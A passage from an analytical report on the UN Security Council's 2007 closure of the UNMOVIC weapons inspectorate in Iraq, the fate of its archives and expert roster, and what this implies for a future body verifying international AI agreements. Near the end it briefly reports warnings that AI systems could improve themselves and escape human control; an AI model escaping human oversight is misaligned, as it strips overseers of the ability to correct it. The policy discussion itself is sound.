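The prospect of an American veto was enough to stop the Council from widening UNMOVIC's mandate, but France and Britain could equally have vetoed UNMOVIC's closure. Findlay thought in 2004 that neither would accept abolition. While the permanent members disagreed, UNMOVIC kept its mandate to inspect a country it could not enter. This suited the United States better than it suited UNMOVIC's supporters, because leaving UNMOVIC on Bolton's backburner did Washington no harm, while UNMOVIC was losing staff and its information about Iraq was going out of date.

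UNMOVIC's many government supporters also seem to have cared less about the outcome than the United States did, and none was prepared to have a serious argument with Washington about it. In April 2003 the Foreign Office said that it did not want UNMOVIC to become a problem between London and Washington. Annan recommended in 2005 that the UN strengthen the Secretary-General's ability to investigate biological attacks, but that year's summit of world leaders did not take this up. A UN panel of experts studied verification in 2006, and disagreements delayed its report.

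When the oil-for-food programme ended, UNMOVIC lost its source of new income and had to live on what remained in the account. Findlay warned in 2004 that this money would eventually run out, but UNMOVIC was still operating in 2007, so a lack of cash did not force the decision to close it. UNMOVIC was also inexpensive compared with the Iraq Survey Group, which spent $300 million in its first three months. Rosenberg put UNMOVIC's budget for the year of the inspections at about $80 million, a quarter of it for renting aircraft, and its budget later fell to $12 million.

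A permanent body would still have needed a new source of funds. If UN members paid for it through their regular contributions, the General Assembly's finance committees would control its budget, wherever the body sat in the UN. To avoid this, Findlay suggested an endowment from wealthy governments and private foundations. At a return of 4 per cent, an endowment of $300 million would have produced $12 million a year. A single year of inspections on the scale of 2002–2003 would have used up more than a quarter of the capital. Some governments might have objected to private donors paying for inspections the Council had ordered. The danger from the finance committees was plausible but remained a prediction, because the Council never approved a permanent body.

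Overlap with the treaty agencies was a good argument against a large organisation. The IAEA already inspected nuclear sites, and the OPCW had covered chemical weapons since 1997. Working with the OPCW would have been awkward, because its member states had to approve any task outside their treaty and its inspectors followed different rules. But the treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectorate, and no treaty covered missiles. Most of UNMOVIC's supporters concentrated on those two fields, and a small body limited to them could have avoided most of the duplication.

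The case for a permanent inspectorate was stronger for biological weapons than for missiles. UNMOVIC could inspect Iraqi missile factories because the Council had imposed a missile limit on a defeated country. Other governments had accepted no such limit, so a permanent missile inspectorate would have had nothing to verify until the Council imposed one on another country. Biological weapons were already illegal almost everywhere, and the Secretary-General already had the authority to investigate their use.

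In early 2007 UNMOVIC was still planning to write a manual for future inspectors, run more courses and expand its work with satellite images. Cleminson pointed out that the Council had still not carried out the review of UNMOVIC's mandate promised in Resolution 1483, or confirmed that Iraq had disarmed.

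## Resolution 1762 and the unfinished disarmament file

On 29 June 2007 the Council finally carried out the promised review and adopted Resolution 1762, which ended UNMOVIC's mandate immediately but did not declare that Iraq had disarmed. The Council never asked UNMOVIC for a verdict, and the United States never showed the inspectors the evidence they needed to reach one. Some of Iraq's old chemical weapons were still in a sealed bunker, and Iraq did not finish disposing of them until 2018.

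### Why closing UNMOVIC took so long

By June 2006 most Council members wanted to end the mandate as soon as possible but disagreed about how, according to Security Council Report (2006), a research group that follows the Council. Some did not want to give up international oversight until Iraq had a legitimate government that could commit itself to arms control treaties. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to cite the Iraq Survey Group's findings. According to the research group's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2008), Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not seen the evidence behind those findings, and wanted UNMOVIC to write a final report.

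Iraq had been asking the Council to close UNMOVIC since March 2005. Iraqi oil revenue paid for the inspectors, and that July Iraq's envoy complained that they cost $1 million a month, according to The Washington Times (2005). In April 2007 Hoshyar Zebari, the foreign minister, wrote that Iraq had no banned weapons and that the mandate no longer had "any legal or technical grounds". Feisal al-Istrabadi, Iraq's deputy ambassador, called the work an "exercise in futility" in The Washington Post's *U.N. Still Looking for Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2007).

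Iraq also had a larger sum at stake than the yearly cost. UNMOVIC's account held more than $300 million when the inspectors left in March 2003. By May 2007, the UN had returned more than $200 million to Iraq, and about $63 million remained after a transfer to pay Iraq's UN dues, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Transfer of Funds from Escrow Account of Monitoring Body* (2007). Iraq could not get that money back while UNMOVIC existed.

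Russia wanted the UN, not the countries that had invaded Iraq, to certify the result, though it did not insist on keeping UNMOVIC. Its deputy ambassador, Konstantin Dolgov, had called for "a final accounting" first, according to The New York Sun's *America and Russia Clash Over Weapons Inspectors*. In May 2007 Aleksandr Yakovenko, of the Russian foreign ministry, acknowledged that UNMOVIC and the IAEA could not report on Iraq's disarmament by themselves and suggested that the United States formally give the UN the results of its own search, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council May Close Iraq Inspection Unit*. Perricos told the Washington Post that the United States had refused UNMOVIC's requests for the Survey Group's classified reports. The inspectors also wanted to visit Iraq one last time.

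In mid-June American and Russian diplomats reached a deal. Varner (2007) reported for Bloomberg that the Council would affirm that Iraq had no banned weapons at the time of the invasion, but the final text contains no such statement. Russia got oral briefings from Perricos and the IAEA just before the vote. In a cable, *Security Council Votes to Terminate Unmovic* (2007), the US Mission to the UN described the briefings as a way to close UNMOVIC "without a written 'final report'." "Suddenly they got in a hurry," Perricos told Kulish (2007), in *UN Weapons Inspection Team for Iraq, UNMOVIC*.

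### What the Council decided

The Council again acted under Chapter VII. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) reproduces the resolution, which has seven operative paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What the Council did | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ended the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA under its Iraq resolutions | Immediate |
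| 2 | Reaffirmed Iraq's disarmament obligations and urged it to join the relevant treaties | None |
| 3 | Invited Iraq to report on its progress with treaties, export laws and dual-use controls | One year |
| 4 | Took note of the briefings by UNMOVIC and the IAEA | – |
| 5 | Asked the Secretary-General to dispose of the archives and property, keeping sensitive information under strict control | Progress report within three months |
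| 6 | Asked the Secretary-General to return the unspent money to Iraq | Three months |
| 7 | Kept the matter on its agenda | – |

Paragraphs 1 and 2 left Iraq with some obligations that nobody would check. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Ends UNMOVIC*, a British official confirmed that Iraq still could not have missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, but no international inspectors would now cover its missiles or any biological weapons work. The IAEA could keep checking the nuclear material at Tuwaitha because Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had done so every year since the invasion, using its ordinary powers under that treaty.

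The Council expected Iraq to monitor its own dual-use trade through a National Monitoring Directorate. Perricos pointed out that the earlier resolutions had given this monitoring to the UN rather than leaving it to "self-monitoring by Iraq's national institutions". The Council also only "invited" Iraq to report. The loss of UN monitoring mattered less in practice than on paper, because UNMOVIC had not been able to inspect anything in Iraq for four years.

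The UN did not return all the money within three months. By November 2007 it had transferred $25.1 million to Iraq and was holding $12 million to pay for the closure, according to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 21 November 2007 from the President of the Security Council* (2007). Together, these sums are about $26 million less than the balance in May. Paragraph 6 let governments first reclaim their 1990s contributions to the inspections, which may explain part of the difference.

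The Council avoided any finding about Iraq's weapons. It recognised that UNMOVIC's operations were "no longer necessary to verify Iraqi compliance", which is a judgement about the need for inspectors. On the weapons themselves, it took note of a letter from US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and British foreign secretary Margaret Beckett. They wrote that their governments had taken "all appropriate steps" to secure, remove or destroy Iraq's "known" weapons of mass destruction and longer-range missiles, an assurance that could not cover anything the coalition had failed to find.

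### The vote

Fourteen members voted for Resolution 1762 and Russia abstained. The verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007), shows that several of the fourteen also had doubts.

Zalmay Khalilzad, the American ambassador, based his case on the Survey Group's work. He said there was no longer any reason to believe that "significant quantities" of Saddam's weapons remained undiscovered. The Daily Star (2007) reported that he also conceded that Washington had underestimated Iraq's weapons in 1991 and overestimated them before the 2003 war. Emyr Jones Parry, for Britain, said, "We are not closing the file, but we are changing the approach." He argued that UNMOVIC had for some time been unable to do anything useful for disarmament, and that the Council should now help Iraq join the treaties.

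Vitaly Churkin, the Russian ambassador, complained that the Council was ending the mandate without a certificate from UNMOVIC. He said the resolution left unclear whether Iraq had possessed banned weapons in March 2003. Russia had repeatedly asked the sponsors to submit the relevant parts of the Survey Group's report, which the US Mission to the UN understood to mean the classified parts. Churkin said Russia let the resolution pass because the issue had dragged on for so long and the sponsors had met some of its requirements (Voice of America, 2007).

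South Africa and Indonesia shared Russia's main complaint but voted in favour. Dumisani Kumalo, the South African ambassador, would have preferred to close the mandate "on the basis of a United Nations report". He also thought the text was unclear about what would happen to the archives and the roster. Indonesia wanted a technical assessment of the open questions first, but accepted that verifying all of them would be difficult.

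France was more cautious than either sponsor about what had been established. Its ambassador, Jean-Marc de La Sablière, only "took note" of the American and British assurances. He wanted the Council to affirm that UN inspections had eliminated the banned programmes and to acknowledge that a low level of uncertainty remained. The resolution does neither. But France agreed that the remaining doubt no longer justified an exceptional monitoring regime against a sovereign, elected government. China said it was agreeing to Iraq's request.

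Russia was right that the Council had relied on two governments with a direct interest in the matter. But those governments had gone to war over the weapons and had an interest in finding them, so they are unlikely to have falsely reported that none existed. UNMOVIC had also reached a similar conclusion before the invasion. The lack of a certificate is a stronger objection to how the Council closed the file than to the finding that Iraq had no stockpiles.

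In *A Farewell to Arms Control*, Ritter argued that Washington and London wanted UNMOVIC closed so that inspectors could not officially record that Iraq had been disarmed, which would have revived the argument over why they had invaded. The American refusal to share the Survey Group's files is consistent with this. But the Survey Group had published its main conclusion in 2004, and Khalilzad was now openly admitting the error, so a UN certificate would have revealed little. Iraq also had reasons for wanting UNMOVIC closed, and Ritter found it hard to imagine inspectors working safely there in 2007.

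### What Perricos told the Council

The meeting was on Perricos's last working day at the UN. He told the Council that the Survey Group's main finding agreed with UNMOVIC's own, and then described what UNMOVIC still did not know:

- **Dual-use equipment.** UNMOVIC had known the location of more than 7,900 items in March 2003. Apart from a few that had turned up abroad, it did not know where they were now.
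- **Missiles.** Iraq had not destroyed 25 of its Al Samoud 2 missiles before the inspectors left, and 326 SA-2 engines were missing.
- **Technical documents.** Iraqis who had worked on the weapons might have kept blueprints or production instructions, which inspectors called "cookbooks".
- **Anthrax.** The Survey Group had reported that Iraqis dumped large quantities of liquid anthrax in Baghdad in 1991, but not whether they had killed the spores first. If they had not, someone might be able to recover the strain and grow it.
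- **Muthanna.** The Survey Group had found munitions and traces of chemical agents in the breached bunkers. UNMOVIC could no longer say what was there.

The report of dumping in Baghdad supports UNMOVIC's earlier doubt that Iraq had destroyed all its anthrax at Al Hakam. But it also suggests that Iraq got rid of at least some of the missing anthrax soon after the 1991 war rather than keeping it as a weapon.

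Most of the items on the list had certainly existed. Inspectors had counted the Al Samoud missiles and recorded the dual-use equipment, and UNSCOM had sealed the Muthanna bunkers, but UNMOVIC lost track of them because of the invasion and the looting that followed. The gaps that had divided the Council before the war were different, because UNSCOM and UNMOVIC had often been unable to tell whether a missing stock had ever existed.

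Perricos was therefore less worried about the Iraqi government than about insurgents, who had already added chlorine, an industrial chemical the UN had once monitored, to their bombs. "Look, Iraq is not Denmark," he had told the Washington Post, pointing out that Iraqis had made botulinum toxin, anthrax, VX and sarin. But UNMOVIC was monitoring Iraq from New York through satellite images, so it could do little to stop looters from selling fermenters.

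### The "residue of uncertainty"

Perricos told the Council that even good inspections could not make anyone completely certain that a country had disarmed. He and Blix had both called the remaining doubt an unavoidable "residue of uncertainty". He thought inspectors could have settled some of the open questions by taking samples, interviewing people and reading the Survey Group's documents, but that others would have stayed open whatever they did.

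In 1991 the Council had meant to manage this remaining uncertainty through ongoing monitoring. Resolution 1762 ended the monitoring without resolving the uncertainty. Perricos said it was up to the Council to decide whether to accept that. As a partial remedy, he suggested that Iraq join the Chemical Weapons Convention and admit OPCW inspectors. He told Kulish that Iraq should at least sign the latest arms control agreements before the Council ended the mandate.

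Other people who knew the subject well thought the inspectors had nothing left to find. Duelfer said of them, "I think they understand the distance their work is from reality." Carne Ross, a former British diplomat who had helped draft Resolution 1284, told the Washington Post that the reason for the inspectors "disappeared the day Baghdad fell". Ritter, the harshest of the three, called the demand to prove a negative a "disease" that had infected UNSCOM and then UNMOVIC, and he dismissed Perricos's remaining doubts as fanciful.

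They were probably right that no hidden arsenal remained. The Survey Group had questioned the people who ran the programmes, and four more years of occupation had turned up only old, abandoned munitions. Ritter's criticism also fits much of the 1990s, when Iraq had to account for every gap before it could escape sanctions. It fits Perricos's briefing less well, because Perricos had accepted that there were no stockpiles and was not asking the Council to punish Iraq for the remaining gaps.

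UNMOVIC might still have learned more without sending anyone into a war zone, because its staff could have read the Survey Group's interviews and site reports in New York. They knew the old programmes well and might have been able to settle some of the open questions. Washington may have had good reasons to protect its informants, but it could have withheld their names and still shared a good deal of the material. At UNMOVIC's rate of spending, a few more months to write a proper assessment would have cost less than $1 million a month. No file in Washington could have shown where the 7,900 items of looted equipment had gone, however, and by 2007 many of them were presumably scrap.

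The American diplomats did not regret the lack of a final inspection or report. They wrote in the cable from the US Mission to the UN that, given the past animosity over Iraq's weapons, the closure "went as smoothly as we could have hoped for".

### Iraq joins the Chemical Weapons Convention

Iraq sent the Council the requested report on 29 May 2008, a month before the one-year deadline. It had first promised in 2004 to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, but its accession law came into force only in the autumn of 2008, "after long administrative delays", according to US Embassy Baghdad's *Iraq Enacts Chemical Weapons Convention* (2008). Iraq deposited its accession papers on 13 January 2009, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General* (2009). It became the 186th member on 12 February, according to the OPCW's *Iraq Joins the Chemical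 Weapons Convention* (2009).

For more than nineteen months after UNMOVIC's mandate ended, no international body had the right to inspect Iraq's chemical industry. The Council could have avoided that gap if it had followed Perricos's advice and waited for Iraq to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. But Iraq would have had to keep paying for UNMOVIC, and the inspectors would still have been in New York rather than Iraq.

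New members of the convention must declare any chemical weapons they have. According to the OPCW's annual report for 2009, Iraq declared that it had some, and at the end of that year it was one of five declared possessors (OPCW, 2010). The declared weapons were remnants in two bunkers at Muthanna, so the declaration was consistent with the finding that Saddam had no usable stockpile. It did not strictly contradict the letter from Rice and Beckett either, because they had listed securing weapons among the steps taken, and coalition forces had worked to seal the site. But one of Perricos's open questions had concerned real chemical weapons, and the Council had ended the mandate without knowing their condition.

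According to a cable from the US Embassy The Hague (2009), an Iraqi official said in April 2009 that Iraq also could not yet identify what was left in the bunkers, or destroy it. He hoped that American troops would provide security there. He advised the OPCW not to begin inspections that year, because Iraq expected instability around its elections.

### The end of the restrictions

On 15 December 2010 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1957, which ended the weapons restrictions it had imposed in 1991, along with limits on civilian nuclear work. The text, in the United Nations' *Security Council Takes Action to End Iraq Sanctions, Terminate Oil-For-Food Programme* (2010), lists the commitments that persuaded the Council:

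| Date | Iraq's commitment |
|---|---|
| 2008 | Signed the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights |
| 12 February 2009 | Became a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention |
| 17 February 2010 | Began applying the Additional Protocol before ratifying it |
| 11 August 2010 | Subscribed to the Hague Code of Conduct on ballistic missiles |

The Council urged Iraq to ratify the protocol soon and decided to review its progress after a year. It did not return to the questions Perricos had left open about what weapons Iraq once had, and now judged Iraq by the rules the country accepted for the future.

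The Associated Press (2010) called the decision a symbolic step, since Iraq's constitution and treaties already ruled out weapons of mass destruction. That was true of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but the decision also ended the 150-kilometre limit on missile range, which had forced Iraq to destroy its Al Samoud 2 missiles in 2003. Nothing replaced that limit, since the Hague Code is voluntary and does not restrict range.

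Muthanna took longest to deal with. Iraq began destroying the remnants in the bunkers in 2017, and in March 2018 the head of the OPCW gave it a certificate of completion, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. The OPCW also confirmed the destruction of four former production plants. It let Iraq convert a fifth to other uses, on condition that inspectors could keep visiting for another ten years.

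## What became of the archives and the experts

The Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, reported on UNMOVIC's files and property within the three months the Council had allowed, but UNMOVIC's staff needed eight months to finish the work. The office closed on 29 February 2008. The UN sealed most of the archive until at least 2038 and the most sensitive papers until at least 2068, but it did much less to keep the experts together.

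### What is in the archive

In August 2007 UNMOVIC's spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said the office had 1,400 linear feet (about 430 metres) of files, according to The New York Sun's *Iraq Chemical Agent Is Found in U.N. Office*. Ban's final report to the Council, in June 2008, put the total at about 1,000 feet after sorting. These files filled more than 1,200 boxes and some 8,500 folders, and the archive also included 400 gigabytes of mapping data.

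The sensitive papers include Iraq's declarations, its purchasing records and the inspectors' reports, according to Security Council Report's *Update Report No. 10*. Governments had supplied other material in confidence, such as intelligence, overhead photographs and notices of exports to Iraq. The files also name people, companies and countries that provided material for the weapons programmes.

The most dangerous papers are the UN's own "cookbooks", which include instructions for making VX and turning anthrax into a weapon, according to The Herald.

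In his last briefing to the UN Security Council, Perricos said UNMOVIC would classify the archive on the two principles it had used to edit the Compendium. The first was to withhold technical information that could help someone build banned weapons. The second was to protect confidences, including the names of individuals, foreign companies, banks and countries. Disclosing these could embarrass someone or break a promise to a government.

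### Sealed until 2038 and 2068

Ban asked the UN Security Council how long to keep the files closed. In its letter of 21 November 2007, the Council suggested 30 years for "confidential" papers and 60 years for "strictly confidential" ones. Ban adopted both periods and counted them from 1 March 2008, the day after UNMOVIC closed.

| | Confidential | Strictly confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum period | 30 years | 60 years |
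| Earliest possible opening | 1 March 2038 | 1 March 2068 |
| Age of a 1991 document by then | About 47 years | About 77 years |
| Ordinary UN rule | Closed for 20 years after creation | Closed until the UN declassifies it |

Under the ordinary rules, set out in a UN Archives guide, a confidential inspection report from 1991 would have opened in 2011, and the last of UNMOVIC's confidential papers would open by early 2028. The 30-year restriction on UNMOVIC's archives began only when it closed, so the 1991 report will stay shut for at least 27 years longer than usual.

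Nothing opens automatically in 2038 or 2068 either. Once the period ends, the Secretary-General reviews the papers every five years and consults any government that supplied information in confidence. The Secretary-General can then recommend declassification to the Council under a "non-objection procedure", in which the proposal passes unless a member objects. A single Council member could therefore keep a file closed in 2038 and again at the next review.

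### Who may see the files earlier

The Council allowed UN member states and relevant international organisations to request earlier access, case by case. It named the IAEA, the OPCW and the UN Environment Programme as examples of such organisations. Including the Environment Programme makes sense because the files could help with cleaning up old weapons sites in Iraq. The letter does not provide for historians or former inspectors to apply on their own behalf, and it gives Iraq no special right to see its own declarations.

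The Council suggested that a three-person committee consider the reasons for each request and send it a recommendation, again under the non-objection procedure. Ban's final report provided for a standing committee of one senior official each from the UN's disarmament, legal and political departments. No public record shows that the committee has ever granted a request, or that anyone has made one. The UN may handle such requests in private.

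Any unclassified UNMOVIC papers are also hard to consult. UN Archives closed its New York reading room on 1 June 2026 to prepare for a move and does not expect to reopen it before 2028. Until then, it will give priority to UN staff and diplomats and help outside researchers if it can.

### Was so much secrecy justified?

The case for sealing the production instructions is strong. The chemistry of VX does not go out of date, so a recipe from 1990 will be about as dangerous in 2068 as it was in 2008. Insurgents, Perricos's main worry, might need only small quantities.

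The promises to governments also mattered, because UNMOVIC had depended on intelligence that they expected it to protect. If the UN had published that material once it no longer needed them, the next inspectors would probably have received less.

But a future inspector could learn a great deal from the same archive, and some of the inspectors' lessons would not help anyone produce anthrax. Buchanan told The Herald that the UN had sent leading weapons experts to a factory that Iraq said made single-cell protein, an animal feed. He thought experts on the protein would have seen within five minutes that the factory was not set up to make it. Inspectors also learned not to treat missing safety equipment as evidence that a site was harmless, because Iraqi weapons makers did without containment systems that other countries would have used.

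UNMOVIC put lessons like these in the Compendium, so the secrecy does less harm. But while the inspection reports stay sealed, outsiders cannot search them for mistakes that UNMOVIC missed or chose to leave out.

The useful and the dangerous material are also not always easy to separate. A detailed account of how Iraq deceived inspectors would help train future inspectors, but it would also help a government planning the same deception. UNMOVIC's staff were best placed to tell the two apart, and while they were still in post they could release information selectively. Around mid-2006, they gave Iraq extensive information to help it prepare the inventory of past chemical weapons work that it would have to submit to the OPCW. After February 2008, Iraq would have needed a committee's approval and no objection from any of the fifteen Council members to get the same help.

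The UN was right to seal the production instructions, and it could reasonably have kept them closed indefinitely. Applying fixed closure periods to whole classes of documents was cruder, and it postponed the first general review until few of the people who wrote the files will be available to explain them. An inspector who was 40 during the 2003 inspections will be 75 in 2038 and would be 105 in 2068.

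### Equipment, tapes and leftover money

The Council wanted Iraq to receive any property that was neither sensitive nor subject to export controls. The UN would dispose of the rest in consultation with whoever had sold or donated it. By June 2008 the UN had returned some of the non-sensitive property to Iraq. The Herald reported that the IAEA would get surveillance cameras and that some equipment would go to the OPCW. UN News reported that UNMOVIC also disposed of a mobile chemical laboratory moved from Baghdad to Kuwait.

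The UN destroyed some of the records, including tapes from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras up to 1998. Most of the footage presumably showed ordinary factory work and had little lasting value, but nobody can now check what UNSCOM concluded from it against the tapes.

The Council asked for monthly updates on the closure and quarterly figures on spending from the $12 million the UN had kept to pay for it, but Ban did not provide the monthly updates. The final report said any money left over would go to the Development Fund for Iraq, the account that received Iraq's oil revenue.

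The Council had also asked how the UN would protect the archive. By the time of the final report, more than three months after UNMOVIC closed, the UN had improved security around the outside of the building but was still creating a secure storage area inside for UNMOVIC's files.

### The packages of August 2007

The Council had a particular reason to worry about security. On 24 August 2007, staff packing up UNMOVIC's office, a few blocks from UN headquarters, found two small plastic packages containing metal and glass containers. They looked up the packages' inventory numbers, and the records suggested that one held phosgene (a choking agent widely used in the First World War) suspended in oil, and that the other held sealed tubes of reference chemicals for calibrating laboratory equipment.

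*UN weapons inspectors say archived vials from Iraq pose no immediate threat*, from UN News, reports that UNMOVIC's chemical experts sealed the packages and put them in a safe in a secured room. It also reports that they found no toxic vapour in the air. The UN announced the discovery on 30 August. Hazardous materials specialists then removed the packages while the office was evacuated, and American authorities had the contents analysed.

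UN News' *Suspicious material found in UN office not harmful, US authorities conclude* (2007) reported that the analysis found nothing harmful. The supposed phosgene appeared to be a commercial solvent. Ban had meanwhile appointed a three-member panel to find out how the packages had reached New York, why nobody had noticed them earlier and whether staff had followed safety procedures. The panel also concluded that the substance was "non-hazardous", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel*.

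The packages had apparently come from Iraq in 1996, when UNSCOM was in charge. Such items would normally have gone straight to a laboratory, and UNMOVIC said it did not know how the packages had ended up in its office. Security Council Report's *October 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) expected the incident to make the Council pay closer attention to the plans for the archive.

The packages turned out not to be dangerous, but UNMOVIC's inventory had apparently misdescribed one of them. UNMOVIC still had chemical weapons experts on hand to deal with the packages safely. If the packages had gone unnoticed into a box for the archive, the next person to open it might have had only the inventory to go on.

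### The last of the staff

UNMOVIC had 21 staff in September 2007 and 16 by February 2008. Contracts ended on 29 February for all but three support staff, who stayed another three months to deal with remaining business. Buchanan moved to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). There is no public account of where most of the others went.

Peter Prosser, who had headed biological analysis at UNMOVIC, helped sort the archive and told The Herald the work was almost like going to your own funeral. He also recalled inviting David Kelly, a British biological weapons expert and UNSCOM inspector, to speak to his team in Iraq. Prosser used to tell the team they would learn more from Kelly in an hour and a half than from him in a week and a half. Kelly died in 2003, and the records of his work that went into the archive could hardly replace a conversation with him.

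### A roster that nobody inherited

UNMOVIC also left behind a roster of trained outside experts. There were 380 according to Perricos in June 2007, and 350, from more than 50 countries, according to the final report. UNMOVIC held the last of its 39 training courses, on petrochemical technologies, in Qatar from 9 to 22 June 2007, a week before the Council ended the mandate.

The experts had jobs elsewhere, so they did not lose their skills when UNMOVIC closed. But no organisation took over keeping in touch with them, training them and calling them up. Buchanan predicted that the roster would "wither". He pointed out that its members cost the UN nothing from day to day, which was true of their salaries, but keeping them ready had required a headquarters to organise courses and governments to host them.

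Before the closure, Council members disagreed about whether to preserve this expertise, for example by keeping a roster. They did not settle the matter in Resolution 1762, and in their letter of November 2007 they gave instructions about files, property and money but not about experts. In his final report, which came after the permanent staff had left, Ban said only that the world could benefit "if practical ways were found" to preserve the experience.

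Brian Mullady, a former American army colonel who had recruited inspectors for UNMOVIC around the world, told The Herald that he hated to see the capability go. He acknowledged that it was hard to say who would pay for a successor, since money from Iraqi oil had funded UNMOVIC.

### The Secretary-General's list

The closest thing UNMOVIC's experts had to a new home was the list of experts that the UN's disarmament department already kept for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. The list belongs to the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which the General Assembly formally established in 1987. According to the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, 2026), any UN member state can request an investigation if it presents convincing evidence, and the Secretary-General can start one without the Security Council's approval.

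Governments nominate experts and laboratories for the mechanism, which is not a standing body, and the Secretary-General draws on the resulting list when needed, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. UNMOVIC had chosen and trained the people on its roster itself. Transferring them all would have required nominations from more than 50 governments. No public record shows how many of UNMOVIC's experts later joined the Secretary-General's list.

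An article published by the Acronym Institute proposed an independent technical unit for the mechanism, reporting directly to the Secretary-General. It argued that technical independence had made UNMOVIC effective, and that political science dominated the UN's disarmament department. UNODA, the department's successor, still runs the mechanism.

### Syria

The clearest reuse of the inspectors' experience came in 2013. That March, Ban appointed Åke Sellström, a Swedish scientist, to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, according to UN News' *Ban appoints Swedish scientist to lead probe into alleged chemical weapons use* (2013). Sellström had been a chief inspector for UNSCOM in the 1990s. In *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021), he recalled that he had started that job without any training in inspection and learned most of it in Iraq.

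His team in Syria combined interviews, satellite images and intelligence with samples from people and the environment. It reported several incidents of chemical weapons use, though its task was to establish what had happened rather than who was responsible. Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the OPCW found 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons there.

Sellström's appointment shows that experience from Iraq was still valuable fifteen years later. It is weaker evidence that UNMOVIC's roster was useful, because he had learned the work at UNSCOM and the Secretary-General chose him individually. No public record shows how many people trained by UNMOVIC worked on the Syrian investigation.

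In 2015 the Council created another body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify who was responsible for the attacks in Syria. Sellström served as its senior scientific adviser. The mechanism blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two attacks with sulphur mustard. The Council gave it a one-year mandate, renewed it once and then let it lapse in November 2017.

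The inquiry started without permanent, trained staff, and Sellström thought that each of its two mandates had probably produced no more than about six months of effective work. That adds up to at most about a year of the 27 months between August 2015 and November 2017. Trained staff on call could have shortened the delays, but they would not have solved all the inquiry's problems. Sellström also complained that some investigators refused to consider other explanations when the culprit seemed obvious, and he blamed disinformation for undermining trust in the inquiry.

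### What the UN has now

The Secretary-General's list has grown much larger than UNMOVIC's roster. In July 2026 it included 649 qualified experts, 139 expert consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

Most of the experts have probably not taken UNODA's basic course, however. UNODA has held it seven times since 2022, most recently in Johannesburg in July 2026, when it lasted two weeks and had 16 participants. If the other courses were about the same size, the seven trained about 110 people, or about one in six of the qualified experts now on the list. Some of the rest may have trained with their own governments. UNMOVIC, by contrast, had a compulsory month-long course.

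UNODA also relies on voluntary contributions. Canada, Spain and Britain helped pay for the Johannesburg course, and South Africa provided the teaching and facilities. In April 2026 UNODA asked everyone on the list to update their details to find out which skills were missing. It planned a pilot simulation exercise in Italy for the end of the year.

Sellström wrote in 2021 that the mechanism was "relatively naked" because it lacked permanent staff, accredited laboratories and logistical support. Its job is also narrower than UNMOVIC's was, since it does not monitor factories or inspect missiles. Sellström believed that no recognised international arrangement existed for finding a secret biological weapons programme before anyone used the weapons.

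## What a short mandate would cost a body that verifies AI agreements

AI lacks even an equivalent of the Secretary-General's list. As of early December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI developers, and governments are still discussing whether to create one. Most proposals describe what inspectors would check but say little about how long their organisation would last or who would take over its staff and files. The Security Council left the same questions open when it created UNMOVIC, and no one took over that body's roster after it closed.

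### What governments and researchers have proposed

On 23 November 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He was speaking at a summit in Barbados. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that governments needed common methods for verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He left governments to design the oversight. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

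A group of leaders and ministers had made a similar request in September, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems crossed agreed capability thresholds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the signatories on 22 September. The United States, China and Britain had not signed. The Express Tribune called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

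The Security Council could set up an AI inspectorate quickly, as it did UNMOVIC. It has at least taken an interest in AI. Executives from three leading AI companies briefed it on 23 September, amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But the United States and China could each veto a new body, and the Council could later abolish it. A treaty would take longer to negotiate but would be harder to undo.

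*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more detailed design. It is a complete draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that tracks the specialised chips used to train AI models and checks what developers use them for. The treaty would ban the largest training runs, and medium-sized ones would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

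Inspectors would concentrate on chips because they can count them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that current techniques for examining a model's inner workings are not reliable enough to satisfy another party. It describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify instead.

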